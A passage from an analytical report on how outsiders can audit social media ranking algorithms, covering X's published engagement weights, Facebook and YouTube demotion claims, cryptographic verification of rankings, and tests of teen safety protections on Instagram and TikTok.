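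The model also makes an assumption that favours the existing system. To estimate some of the probabilities, the researchers compared notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm with notifications sent at random, and assumed that half of the chosen notifications and none of the random ones had value. If the algorithm had been good at attracting replies without pleasing anyone, the model could have counted those replies as evidence of value. The high figure for replies fits poorly with Epstein and colleagues' later finding that replies on X hardly match people's stated values. Milli, Belli and Hardt suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers, but did not report doing so.

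### What else platforms rank by

Platforms already use many signals other than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues drew their account from a workshop that Milli and colleagues cited in their Twitter audit. Its participants generally believed that giving weight to signals of quality, such as a low clickbait score, often raises long-term retention, even where it reduces engagement at first. Many had found that the posts with the highest predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially in politics and health and among posts reshared through long chains. Posts that appealed to a varied audience tended to be of higher quality.

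Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used predicted survey answers in their ranking or elsewhere. Several said that at least one such prediction was correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys had shown no such link, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for it. This is weaker support for surveys than the audit's summary of the workshop suggested. At one platform, the predictions correlated at only about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they predicted little of what a given user would say about a given post.

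Ranking posts by predicted survey answers can also change other measures. In 2020, Facebook ranked political content by whether users were predicted to say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. Users' overall satisfaction is much harder to change. Most ranking changes alter broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, so only the largest platforms can detect an effect. A company's experiment may therefore show no change in well-being even if there was a small effect on a very large number of people.

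Workshop participants said that a company can try different survey questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, those answers were not an independent check on its quality scores.

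### Experiments with outside researchers

Some companies have let academics analyse their experiments. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the newest-first feed. For *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, some of whom worked for Twitter, compared the two groups using data from almost two million accounts. In six of the seven countries they studied, the ranked feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, it raised the reach of tweets by Conservative politicians by 167% and of those by Liberals by 43%.

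Random assignment makes this experiment much stronger evidence of amplification than a comparison of volunteers' feeds, but the experiment doesn't show what causes the amplification. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation showed that a rule based only on predicted likes and retweets, with no preference for any party, can favour one side. People in the newest-first group may also have followed different accounts over the years because of their feed.

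During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Political attitudes hardly changed. On its own, the study suggests that Facebook's ranking reduced people's exposure to misinformation.

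Bagchi and colleagues objected in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (2024), showing that emergency measures Meta introduced around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud had reduced misinformation in the control group's ranked feeds. This made the newest-first feed look worse than it would have beside Facebook's usual ranking. Meta replied that it had made the measures public at the time.

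That reply answers a charge of secrecy, but it does not settle whether the study's findings apply to the ranking in normal months. The randomised comparison remains valid for the autumn of 2020, when both groups used Facebook under unusual conditions. The experiment could have supported a wider conclusion if it had run for several months after Meta withdrew the measures, or if a third group had kept the ordinary ranking throughout. Bagchi and colleagues' result also shows that Meta could reduce misinformation through ranking when it chose to.

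### Leaks, lawsuits and missing experiments

Lawsuits have made further documents public. In Massachusetts's 2023 case against Meta, an internal document from 2021 described a test of hiding like counts. When people had to turn the setting on, 0.72% hid them, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Low use of a control therefore doesn't show that users don't want it.

In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to the filing, Meta ended a 2020 study called Project Mercury after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed. Participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better. The study also tested leaving Facebook entirely, so it can't show whether the ranking was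 responsible.

Plaintiffs choose documents that help their case, just as whistleblowers and journalists choose those that reveal harm. Such a document can still show that a test took place and what staff concluded from it, but not how typical the test was. A memo by one team may also predate results that led the company to a different conclusion.

Companies also choose which results to publish. In YouTube's published reversals, the company lost some watch time by favouring quality and later regained it. A test in which watch time never recovered would make a less attractive story. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought that published work exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals are more interesting to read about. Sigerson and colleagues could cite only five specific public cases, while a single large platform can run over 100,000 experiments a year. Almost none of the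 industry's experiments lasted long enough for a reversal to appear, so the true rate could be well above or below what the published cases suggest.

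## Published code, disclosed factors and user-facing explanations

Internal documents reach outsiders only when someone leaks them or a court forces their release. Companies also describe their ranking voluntarily, in published code, lists of ranking factors and short explanations attached to posts. To recompute a feed and compare it with what a user saw, an auditor would need the scoring rule, the trained model, the data about that user and the hidden pool of candidate posts. Twitter, now X, has published more of these than other large social networks have, but it has never published all of them.

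### Scoring a post with Twitter's 2023 weights

In March 2023 Twitter put much of its source code on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to its announcement, quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), it chose not to release training data or "model weights", the numbers a neural network learns from data and uses to make predictions. A documentation file in the release did list scoring weights, which are the separate wₖ in the earlier formula.

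New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) reported that a like was worth half a retweet, an ordinary reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author responded to was worth 75. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party page, instead uses a reply weight of 13.5, or 27 times the weight of a like. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the penalties for negative feedback and reports. The table scores one post using these weights and invented probabilities.

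| Predicted action | Weight | Probability (invented) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1% | 0.0050 |
| Retweet | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0020 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.3% | 0.0405 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | 0.05% | 0.0375 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.01% | −0.0074 |
| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.0037 |
| Total | | | 0.0739 |

The two kinds of reply supply 92% of the positive points, although the user is about three times as likely to like the post as to reply to it. With a reply weight of 27, the total would be 0.1144. The penalty for reports would reduce the score to zero if the chance of a report rose from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 4,800.

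The published formula rewarded predicted replies whether or not they were friendly, which supports the explanation that Epstein and colleagues later suggested for the mismatch between users' values and the posts X amplified. But the weights alone don't show which posts benefited, because that also depends on the predictions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the release argued that data matter much more than code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

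Outsiders also had trouble running the code. Twitter's repository, *the algorithm*, had build files for most components but none for the whole system. One critic told Fortune (2023) that the release was a political declaration and would not help developers improve Twitter.

### The 2026 code and its missing parts

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish within seven days all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and to do so again every four weeks with notes on the changes. X released the code on 20 January. According to PPC Land (2026), the repository had no advertising documentation, development history, training data or trained model. It listed 15 predicted behaviours but not their scoring weights, which X said it had left out for security reasons. The code showed the order of the steps and named twelve filters, including ones that remove duplicates and posts containing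 words the user has muted.

The new ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI. The ranker bases its predictions on the user's history of likes, replies and other actions. X said it had removed every input that engineers define by hand, such as a count of how often two people reply to each other.

Removing these features makes the code less informative. In an older system, an auditor might find a line that calculates how often two users interact and trace where the result is used. A transformer can learn the same relationship from examples, but it stores it across a very large number of learned parameters, so no line of code is specific to it. The same code could favour political arguments after training on one set of records and family photographs after training on another. John Thickstun, a computer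 scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026) that such decisions are becoming hidden even from the company's own engineers.

Thickstun called the release a "redacted" version that could not support an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social platforms at the University of Graz, said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. He also told Engadget that the 2023 system scored posts from actual counts of likes and shares, but the formula published for that system already multiplied weights by predicted probabilities. The more important changes were in how the model made its predictions and in what X disclosed. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reported a similar objection from Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, who said the data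 behind the feed was unclear.

X missed its four-week schedule, releasing the next update on 15 May, more than 16 weeks after the first release, according to the repository's notes. The update added a small trained model of about 3 gigabytes, so that outsiders could run retrieval and ranking together, as well as code for placing advertisements and classifying posts. A much larger release followed on 13 August.

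| Part of the system | March 2023 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring weights | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trained ranking model | No | No | Small version | No full production model reported |
| Training data | No | No | No | Synthetic data only |

### What the August weights reveal

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the August code adds 0.5 points for a predicted like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. The code subtracts 43.2 points for a predicted press of "Not interested", 58.8 for muting the author and 234 for a report. The release also contains the production code for training the model.

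With these weights, the post in the earlier table scores about 0.015. The totals for 2023 and 2026 are not comparable, because only the order of scores within one feed matters, but the shares of positive points are more informative. Replies supply 68% of the positive points, down from 85% with the 2023 weights. Antipov lists no separate weight for a reply that the author answers, so both percentages leave that action out.

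Readers soon divided the weight for reports, 234, by the weight for likes, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note explaining that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. X also said that a report is on average over 1,000 times less likely than a like. Predicted reports therefore subtract less than half as much from an average post's score as predicted likes add, since 234/1,000 is 0.234, compared with 0.5 for likes. Similarly, if people copy links 100 times less often than they like posts, link copying adds less to a typical score than likes do, despite its larger weight.

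Viewing time may matter more than its tiny weight suggests. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post by someone who read X's repository with the help of AI, lists about sixty predictions, including a like at 0.5 points and viewing time at 0.004 points per second. If the model expects a user to look at a post for five seconds, that adds 0.02 points, four times as much as a 1% chance of a like. This assumes that the formula uses unadjusted seconds, which can't be confirmed from the weights. X could settle this by publishing the average contribution of each term across a large sample of feeds.

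The code also changes scores after adding up these points. For the author's (k + 1)th post in a feed, the multiplier is:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. Posts from strangers keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. Original posts by people who follow each other get a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. This feature, designed by engineers, affects the feed even though the prediction model contains no such features.

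Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the aim was to let people audit the code and to build a system that people like, trust and find fair. None of the published weights rewards trust or fairness directly. The formula does more than maximise activity, because it heavily penalises posts that users are predicted to report or mute. But these penalties are still based on predicted behaviour, and someone who distrusts a post but keeps reading it can raise its score.

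### Testing whether the live system matches

In July, Musk had promised to publish X's entire codebase and to invite third parties to check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. X showed the August code to outside researchers before publishing it, Business Standard reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. This preview was not the promised check, because reading code does not establish which code the servers run.

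Outsiders can test some details of the published code. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X stores a user's scored candidates for three minutes and can reuse them if the user refreshes the feed. An auditor could load the feeds of many accounts, then immediately publish a post from an account they all follow. The new post should rarely appear if the accounts refresh after two minutes, and should appear more often if they refresh after four. Frequent appearances at two minutes would suggest that the live system differs from the code, or that the accounts had too few stored candidates for X to reuse them.

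A correct prediction from the published code would confirm only the detail being tested. X varies some settings between experimental groups, so two accounts may have different values that are both consistent with the repository. The published code also goes out of date whenever X changes the live system without updating the repository.

Researchers can simulate the effects of published weights. For example, they could rank the same stored posts with a reply weight of 5 and again with one of 13.5, then compare how much hostile material reaches the top. But they have to supply predictions from their own model, perhaps one trained on donated feeds, as in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation of Twitter. The result shows what the weights do with that model and those posts. If X's model predicts replies differently, the same weights could produce a different feed.

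### A possible change in July 2024

*A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (Graham and Andrejevic, 2024) used public engagement counts to look for an unannounced change. It found that engagement with Musk's posts rose suddenly around 13 July 2024, with views up 138%, likes up 187% and retweets up 238%. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views compared with Democratic-leaning ones, but did not show the same advantage in likes or retweets.

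The date makes the result hard to interpret, because on 13 July a gunman shot at Donald Trump and Musk endorsed him, so many more people may have wanted to read Musk's posts. The reported increases imply that likes per view rose by about 20% and retweets per view by about 40%. These ratios would probably have fallen if X had mainly pushed the posts to people who cared less about them. The rise fits an increase in public interest better, although X could have boosted the posts at the same time.

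The extra views for Republican accounts are stronger evidence of a ranking change because likes and retweets did not rise with them. However, Graham and Andrejevic compared only a few accounts, and political news affects views as well as likes. The code Twitter published in 2023 could not show whether engineers changed anything in July 2024. That would require evidence such as a record of X's changes that week, or results from automated accounts if researchers had run them with fixed behaviour before and after the date.

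### Explanations shown to users

X released Under the Hood alongside the August code, a tool that lets some users download a list of labels that may have limited the visibility of their account or posts during the past month. Social Media Today reported that X said it wanted people to be able to check for themselves whether the platform was limiting their reach. The tool began as a pilot for randomly selected accounts that were at least a year old and had at least ten posts in the previous month.

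An account without labels can still lose reach because the model predicts little engagement with its posts. If the list of labels is complete, an empty list therefore rules out a labelled restriction but not a low rank. X also withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that publication would help people evade them. Users who learn that their post has a label therefore cannot check why it was applied.

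TikTok's "Why this video" feature gives reasons for recommending individual videos. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, compared these reasons with the behaviour of automated accounts whose full history they knew. Many reasons were general enough to fit almost any video. Some wrongly referred to actions, such as commenting, that the accounts had never taken.

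A false reason does not prove that TikTok was hiding the real one, since the company may, for example, use one standard sentence for several kinds of interaction. But users can't rely on such explanations to decide which habit to change. A true statement can also mislead them. TikTok might correctly say that someone watched similar videos when it actually recommended the video because it was popular in their country. An auditor could test this with matched accounts that differ only in whether they watched similar videos.

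### Proving which model ranked a feed

Cryptography offers a way to check a ranking without publishing the model. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything beyond that. Kang, Gan and colleagues (2023) proposed applying this to Twitter in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*. The procedure would have three steps:

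1. The company publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters and scoring weights. The code doesn't reveal them, but the company can't change them later and still match it.
2. When the company scores a post, it also creates a proof that the committed model produced this score from the given inputs.
3. The user or an auditor checks the proof against the commitment.

The proof turns the calculation into equations that hold only if every step is correct. Many systems express these equations as polynomials and check them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a billion and the checker picks from about 10⁷⁶ possible points, a false calculation has less than a 1 in 10⁶⁶ chance of passing this check.

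*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to training with a system called ZkAudit. The company also commits to its training data and proves that it trained the model on that data. An auditor can then ask questions about the data or the model, such as whether the system suppressed a particular item, and receive a proof with the answer. The researchers tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommenders, which are far smaller than X's ranker.

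A valid proof does not show that the ranking is good for users. A company could commit to a formula that gives 1,000 points for predicted anger and prove that it applied the formula correctly. It could also leave a post out of the candidate pool or enter false information about a user without invalidating the proof, which covers only the calculation. The auditor would need separate evidence that the inputs were complete and true. If the company also published the scoring weights and proved that they matched the commitment, outsiders could judge the formula as well as confirm its use.

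The main drawback is computing time. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) found that proofs for recommender models are quick to check but can take minutes to create, far too long for a feed that has to load immediately. At five minutes per score, proving the scores of 1,000 candidates for one feed would take about 83 hours on one machine.

Sampling would reduce the number of proofs needed. The company could commit to all of a day's scores, and an auditor would then choose 100 at random and request proofs for them. Those proofs would take a little over eight hours. By the same arithmetic as for hidden check questions, a sample of 100 would almost certainly expose a company that had altered 5% of scores. If it had altered only 0.1%, perhaps to favour one prominent account, the chance of detection would be about 10%. An auditor who suspected such favouritism would do better to request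 proofs for that account's posts.

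## Testing whether harmful content is ranked lower

Platforms delete posts that break their rules, and many also promise to show fewer people the posts that come close to breaking them. Howard and colleagues define this borderline content as harmful material that is very close to being illegal or against a service's terms, but that the service does not judge to be either. Companies make similar promises about misinformation and material unsuitable for minors. An outsider can test such a promise without working out the whole scoring rule, because effective demotion should reduce the number of people who see the demoted posts.

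The platforms' own figures may not show whether harmful content is ranked lower. One measure they use, the violative view rate, estimates the share of views that go to posts that break the platform's rules. Borderline posts don't break the rules, so a platform could report a falling rate while recommending more of them.

An auditor can compare views before and after an announced change, or compare accounts that differ only in declared age or safety setting. They can also measure how quickly harmful recommendations increase as an account engages more with harmful content.

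### Before and after an announced change

Suppose a platform announces that it will demote posts making false medical claims. Before the change, these posts average 1,000 views an hour, and afterwards they average 600. As a control group, the auditor tracks posts that the announcement doesn't cover, such as recipes from accounts of similar size, and finds that their views fell from 1,000 to 900. If the medical posts would otherwise have fallen in the same proportion, the effect of the demotion is:

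(600 / 1,000) / (900 / 1,000) − 1 = −33%

The demotion cut the posts' reach by a third, from an expected 900 views an hour to 600.

This estimate assumes that, without the demotion, the medical posts would have followed the same trend as the recipes. The auditor can check whether the two groups rose and fell together in earlier months, but a health scare in the week of the change would still distort the result. The demotion could also affect the recipes, because other posts fill the places that medical posts lose. If the recipes would have fallen to 850 without these extra places, the true cut is 29%.

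People see a post only if it outscores competing posts, so the effect of a penalty on reach depends on how close the competing scores are. A cut of a third in reach therefore does not necessarily mean that the platform multiplied the posts' scores by two thirds. For example, if the share of users for whom a post scores above x is proportional to 1/xᵅ, multiplying its score by d multiplies its reach by dᵅ. A higher α means that more users are near the cut-off, where a small penalty is enough to hide the post.

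| α (invented) | Multiplier d that cuts reach by a third |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.90 |

Narayanan's simulation showed that resharing can make reach even more sensitive. But some views come from searches and direct links, which a feed penalty does not affect. If these account for 450 of the expected 900 views, views from the feed fell by two thirds, from 450 to 150.

### YouTube's 70% claim

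In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were videos that promoted miracle cures, claimed the earth is flat or made false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The change applied to less than 1% of videos and affected only recommendations, so the videos stayed on the site.

YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* later reported that over 30 changes had cut watch time of this content by an average of 70%. The figure covers only US viewing that came from recommendations of channels people did not subscribe to, and compares four weeks in September and October 2019 with January. To identify such videos, YouTube collects up to nine opinions from outside evaluators on each video in a sample, then trains models on their consensus.

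Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, tested the claim from outside. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos each day. A classifier then used each video's transcript, title, description, tags and comments to estimate how likely it was to promote a conspiracy theory.

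Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of these recommendations shortly before YouTube announced its measures, and briefly fell to 3% in early June 2019. Faddoul and colleagues also calculated this share with more weight given to recommendations beside popular videos, because more people see them. The weighted share peaked at almost 6%, reached its lowest point in May and then rose steadily. By the end of the study it was only 40% lower than at the time of the announcement.

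The 70% and the 40% can both be right, because YouTube counted minutes watched and the crawl counted recommendations. If recommendations fell by 40% and each remaining one led to half as much watch time, perhaps because it was further down the list, total watch time would fall by 70%. YouTube and the crawl may also have counted different videos. If YouTube's models detected 57% of the videos that the outside classifier called conspiratorial, and YouTube cut recommendations of those by 70%, the crawl would show a fall of 40%.

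The results suggest that the labels differed. Faddoul and colleagues found few recommended videos on the three subjects YouTube had named, but many on alternative history, religious prophecy and political conspiracy theories such as QAnon. Ten channels that together had supplied over 20% of conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. The fortyfold drop is too large to be explained only by the tendency of channels picked for an unusually high share to fall back towards the average. Faddoul and colleagues infer that YouTube was deciding mostly channel by channel.

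The crawl had no control group of unaffected videos. It measured conspiracy videos as a share of recommendations, so a general drop in traffic would not distort the result, but a change in the supply of these videos could. The share peaked just before the announcement, and creators may have been losing interest in some of the theories anyway. For the coronavirus outbreak, however, a shortage of videos cannot be the explanation, because the crawl found no conspiracy videos about it among the recommendations even though YouTube hosted many.

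This is good evidence that YouTube demoted some material, but it doesn't verify the 70% figure. The crawler also used no login or cookies, so it can't show what YouTube recommended to people with a history of watching conspiracy videos.

### How labelling errors hide a real change

A classifier's mistakes matter more when harmful material is rare. YouTube says that borderline videos make up less than 1% of American viewing. If 100 of every 10,000 recommendations are harmful, a classifier that catches 86% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will flag 86 harmful recommendations and 99 harmless ones.

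| Per 10,000 recommendations (invented) | Before | After a 70% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 30 |
| Harmful and flagged | 86 | 26 |
| Harmless but flagged | 99 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 185 | 126 |

The auditor would report a drop of 32% instead of 70%. Faddoul and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting each flagged video by the probability that it was conspiratorial. They had checked these probabilities by hand on 340 videos. The weights could still become inaccurate if the mix of videos changed. For example, a mainstream documentary about aliens may use many of the same words as the conspiracy videos that YouTube had demoted.

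### Facebook's penalty for repeat offenders

Facebook says it reduces the distribution of pages, groups and websites that repeatedly share misinformation. A Facebook employee told a journalist that two strikes within 90 days could trigger the penalty. *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions* (Vincent, Théro and Shabayek, 2022) looked for the penalty's effects in public data. The researchers could not see how many people viewed a post, so they counted its likes, shares and comments.

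| What they compared | Sample | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days after and before a group received a penalty notice | 81 groups that had posted the notice | −16% |
| Periods with two strikes and other periods | 138 groups | −31% |
| Periods with two strikes and other periods | 275 websites with widely shared false articles | −41% |
| Periods with two strikes and other periods | 168 other websites, mostly with smaller audiences | −47% |

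Vincent and colleagues did not know when Facebook had applied a penalty, so they inferred the penalty periods from fact-checkers' ratings. They think this made the measured effects too small, because some penalised days would have fallen in the comparison periods.

Something other than demotion might also reduce a group's engagement around the time it shares false links. An earlier study by Théro and Vincent helps to rule this out. In 2019 and 2020, before Facebook widely enforced the rule against groups, repeat-offender groups showed no such drop, while pages, which the rule already covered, temporarily lost about half their engagement per post. The drop among groups appeared in the year Facebook started enforcing the rule against them, which is hard to explain without the demotion.

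The size of the effect is less certain. When a post reaches fewer casual readers, the remaining audience may be loyal members who like and share more readily, so views could have fallen further than engagement. In May 2021, Facebook also extended penalties to individual accounts, according to *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (Facebook, 2021). Part of the later drop in groups may therefore come from penalties on their members.

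Total engagement with these groups and websites did not show a lasting decline that the policy could explain. Engagement with the websites on Facebook rose until mid-2020 and then fell until late 2021. Shares of the same websites on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers, followed the same pattern, so the decline on Facebook probably had another cause. Without Twitter as a control, an auditor could have credited Facebook's policy with the decline.

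Vincent and colleagues found no substantial change in what penalised groups posted. The typical group went from 14.4 posts a day to 11.9, a difference that could be due to chance, and the share of links to unreliable websites stayed at about 10%. Groups could escape the penalty by deleting the false post. The paper discloses that Vincent heads Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation that supplied some of the data and has Facebook as a customer.

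Activity may also move to places outsiders can't measure. *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation produced only temporary progress*, a Tech Policy Press article on Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation, quotes Cornell Tech professor Mor Naaman as saying it would be hard to tell without Facebook's data how much activity had moved to private groups.

### A demotion that failed for months

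In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The system was distributing posts from repeat offenders that it should have demoted, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause at first, and the surge subsided and returned several times before they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The Verge obtained an internal report on the incident and made it public in *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022).

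According to that internal report, the fault may have exposed up to half of all News Feed views to harmful material. Facebook's systems had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Meta, Facebook's owner, confirmed the fault but said it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) quotes a spokesman as saying that The Verge had "vastly overstated" the problem.

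The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A 30% rise in views of a few offenders would barely change an average across all posts, and a temporary rise may not show up in a long-term metric. The rise was also smaller than a complete failure of demotion would probably have caused. Vincent and colleagues measured a 41% drop in engagement for one set of websites. If demotion normally cut these accounts' views by the same percentage, switching it off entirely would raise their views by 69%. The fault may therefore have affected only some posts, or demotion may normally reduce views by less than 41%.

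An outside auditor sampling ordinary feeds would have struggled to notice the failure. If posts from repeat offenders made up 1% of a feed, a 30% rise would take them to 1.3%, and an auditor would need about 20,000 independent posts from each period to detect it reliably. Tracking the engagement of known offenders would work better, because Facebook should be demoting every post in the sample. The auditor would have to monitor them all year, since no announcement preceded the failure. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, blamed the company's size. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's Civic Integrity team, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in a large system and that outsiders need enough transparency to help catch them.

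### Matched accounts and Instagram's teen protections

An auditor can test a claim about minors by creating pairs of accounts with declared ages of 13 and 25 and using both in the same way. Suppose harmful videos make up 4% of the teen accounts' feeds and 10% of the adult accounts' feeds. The teen protections then cut the share by 60%, although 4% may still be too much. If the share is 4% for both, the protections have no effect on it, even though the teen feeds contain as much harmful material as in the first case.

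The two accounts will build up different histories if each reacts to what it sees, so the auditor could start by replaying the same recorded history on both, as Kaplan and colleagues did with cloned TikTok accounts. *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* (Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra, 2025) advises checking that automated accounts display the trait they are meant to imitate. This matters here because a platform that estimates age from behaviour could treat the supposed adult as a teenager, which would hide the effect of the protections. If the platform lets teenagers change a safety setting, the auditor can avoid that problem by comparing two accounts registered as 13-year-olds, one with the setting on and the other with it off.

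The most prominent tests of teen protections on Instagram examined whether individual safety tools work, rather than whether harmful content is ranked lower. In March 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta director turned whistleblower, tried the tools on test accounts, and researchers at New York University and Northeastern University checked his results that summer. Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025) reports that 64% of the tools were ineffective and only 17% worked as Meta described.

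The tests covered 47 of Instagram's 53 listed safety tools, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*, and mostly involved sending messages and comments between test accounts. They examined the app's design, not its content or moderation, so the 64% figure is weak evidence of how Instagram ranks posts for teenagers. Meta told the BBC that the report "repeatedly misrepresents our efforts to empower parents and protect teens", as quoted in Overturned's *Instagram's Teen Accounts are Sugar Pills for Parents, not Safety for Kids*.

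A larger test in 2026 has the same limitation. The Cybersafety Research Center, run by the same two universities, tried 86 youth safety features on four platforms and judged that 35 both worked and were easy enough to find. The failure rate was 73% on Snapchat, 66% on Instagram, 55% on YouTube and 50% on TikTok, according to Scripps News' *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*. A feature hidden deep in the settings counted as a failure even if it worked once switched on.

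The companies largely disputed the findings, and one dispute shows how a test can check for something the company never promised. The researchers posted bullying comments between teen accounts on Instagram and did not see the prompt asking users to reconsider. Instagram replied that the prompt is not meant to appear when the two people follow each other.

Auditors may soon be able to test whether Instagram ranks harmful posts lower by comparing teen accounts with and without its algorithm. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, reported in December that Meta had begun letting American teenagers opt out of the algorithm, as the first part of a settlement over social media harms. An auditor could give pairs of teen accounts the same history, then opt out one account in each pair. If the algorithm demotes harmful posts effectively, the account that keeps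 it should see fewer of them among posts available to both.

### How exposure grows with engagement

A demotion can work for the average user and still fail for someone who keeps watching harmful videos. To test for this, an auditor can run several groups of accounts, with each group watching a different share of the videos it receives on a harmful subject and skipping the rest. Repeating the test with a harmless subject shows how strongly the platform normally responds to what an account watches. The figures below are invented.

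| Share of on-topic videos watched | Cooking in the feed | Self-harm in the feed, no demotion | Self-harm in the feed, effective demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 13% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 35% | 25% | 1.5% |

For every 10 percentage points of extra watching, cooking's share of the feed rises by 3 points. Self-harm's share rises by 2.4 points without demotion and only 0.1 points with it. A share that barely rises could also mean that few self-harm videos are available, so the auditor should check whether a search still finds plenty. Pecher and colleagues found that TikTok personalised feeds less strongly for vaccines and climate change than for cooking, which could be explained by either demotion or a shortage of videos.

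Faddoul and colleagues measured a related slope on YouTube, where the more conspiratorial a video was, the more conspiracy videos were recommended after it. The slope flattened during 2019, roughly in proportion to the overall drop in conspiracy recommendations. People who had just watched a conspiracy video were therefore also recommended fewer of them, but they were still far more likely than others to be recommended another.

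Tests of TikTok's teen feeds have found steep increases in harmful recommendations, but they did not isolate the effect of demotion. In late 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, ran six accounts registered as 13-year-olds in the United States, Britain and Ireland. It used them to watch and like videos about exercise and appearance, then to search for "looksmaxxing", a trend for extreme self-improvement. The accounts received 19 times as many recommendations related to suicide and self-harm in the second hour as in the first, according to UA.News' *TikTok рекомендовал видео о самоповреждении тестовым аккаунтам подростков*. The researchers judged that one in four videos recommended in the second hour broke TikTok's rules.

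ProKazan's *TikTok обвинили в рекомендациях опасных видео для подростков* adds that harmful recommendations tripled once the accounts searched for the trend. This suggests TikTok's protections did not stop the accounts from reaching harmful material quickly. But the searches came after an hour of watching and liking, so the comparison can't separate the effect of searching from that of accumulated viewing. The test also had no harmless subject or adult account for comparison. A 19-fold increase can start from a very small share, such as 0.1%, which would rise to 1.9%.

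TikTok replied that the accounts did not behave like real teenagers. The six accounts did move quickly, going through 6,781 videos in about two hours each, or roughly six seconds per video. The objection is a good reason not to treat one video in four as typical of teenagers' feeds. It is less persuasive against the finding that safeguards failed for accounts that showed a strong interest, because demotion most needs to protect users who show that interest.

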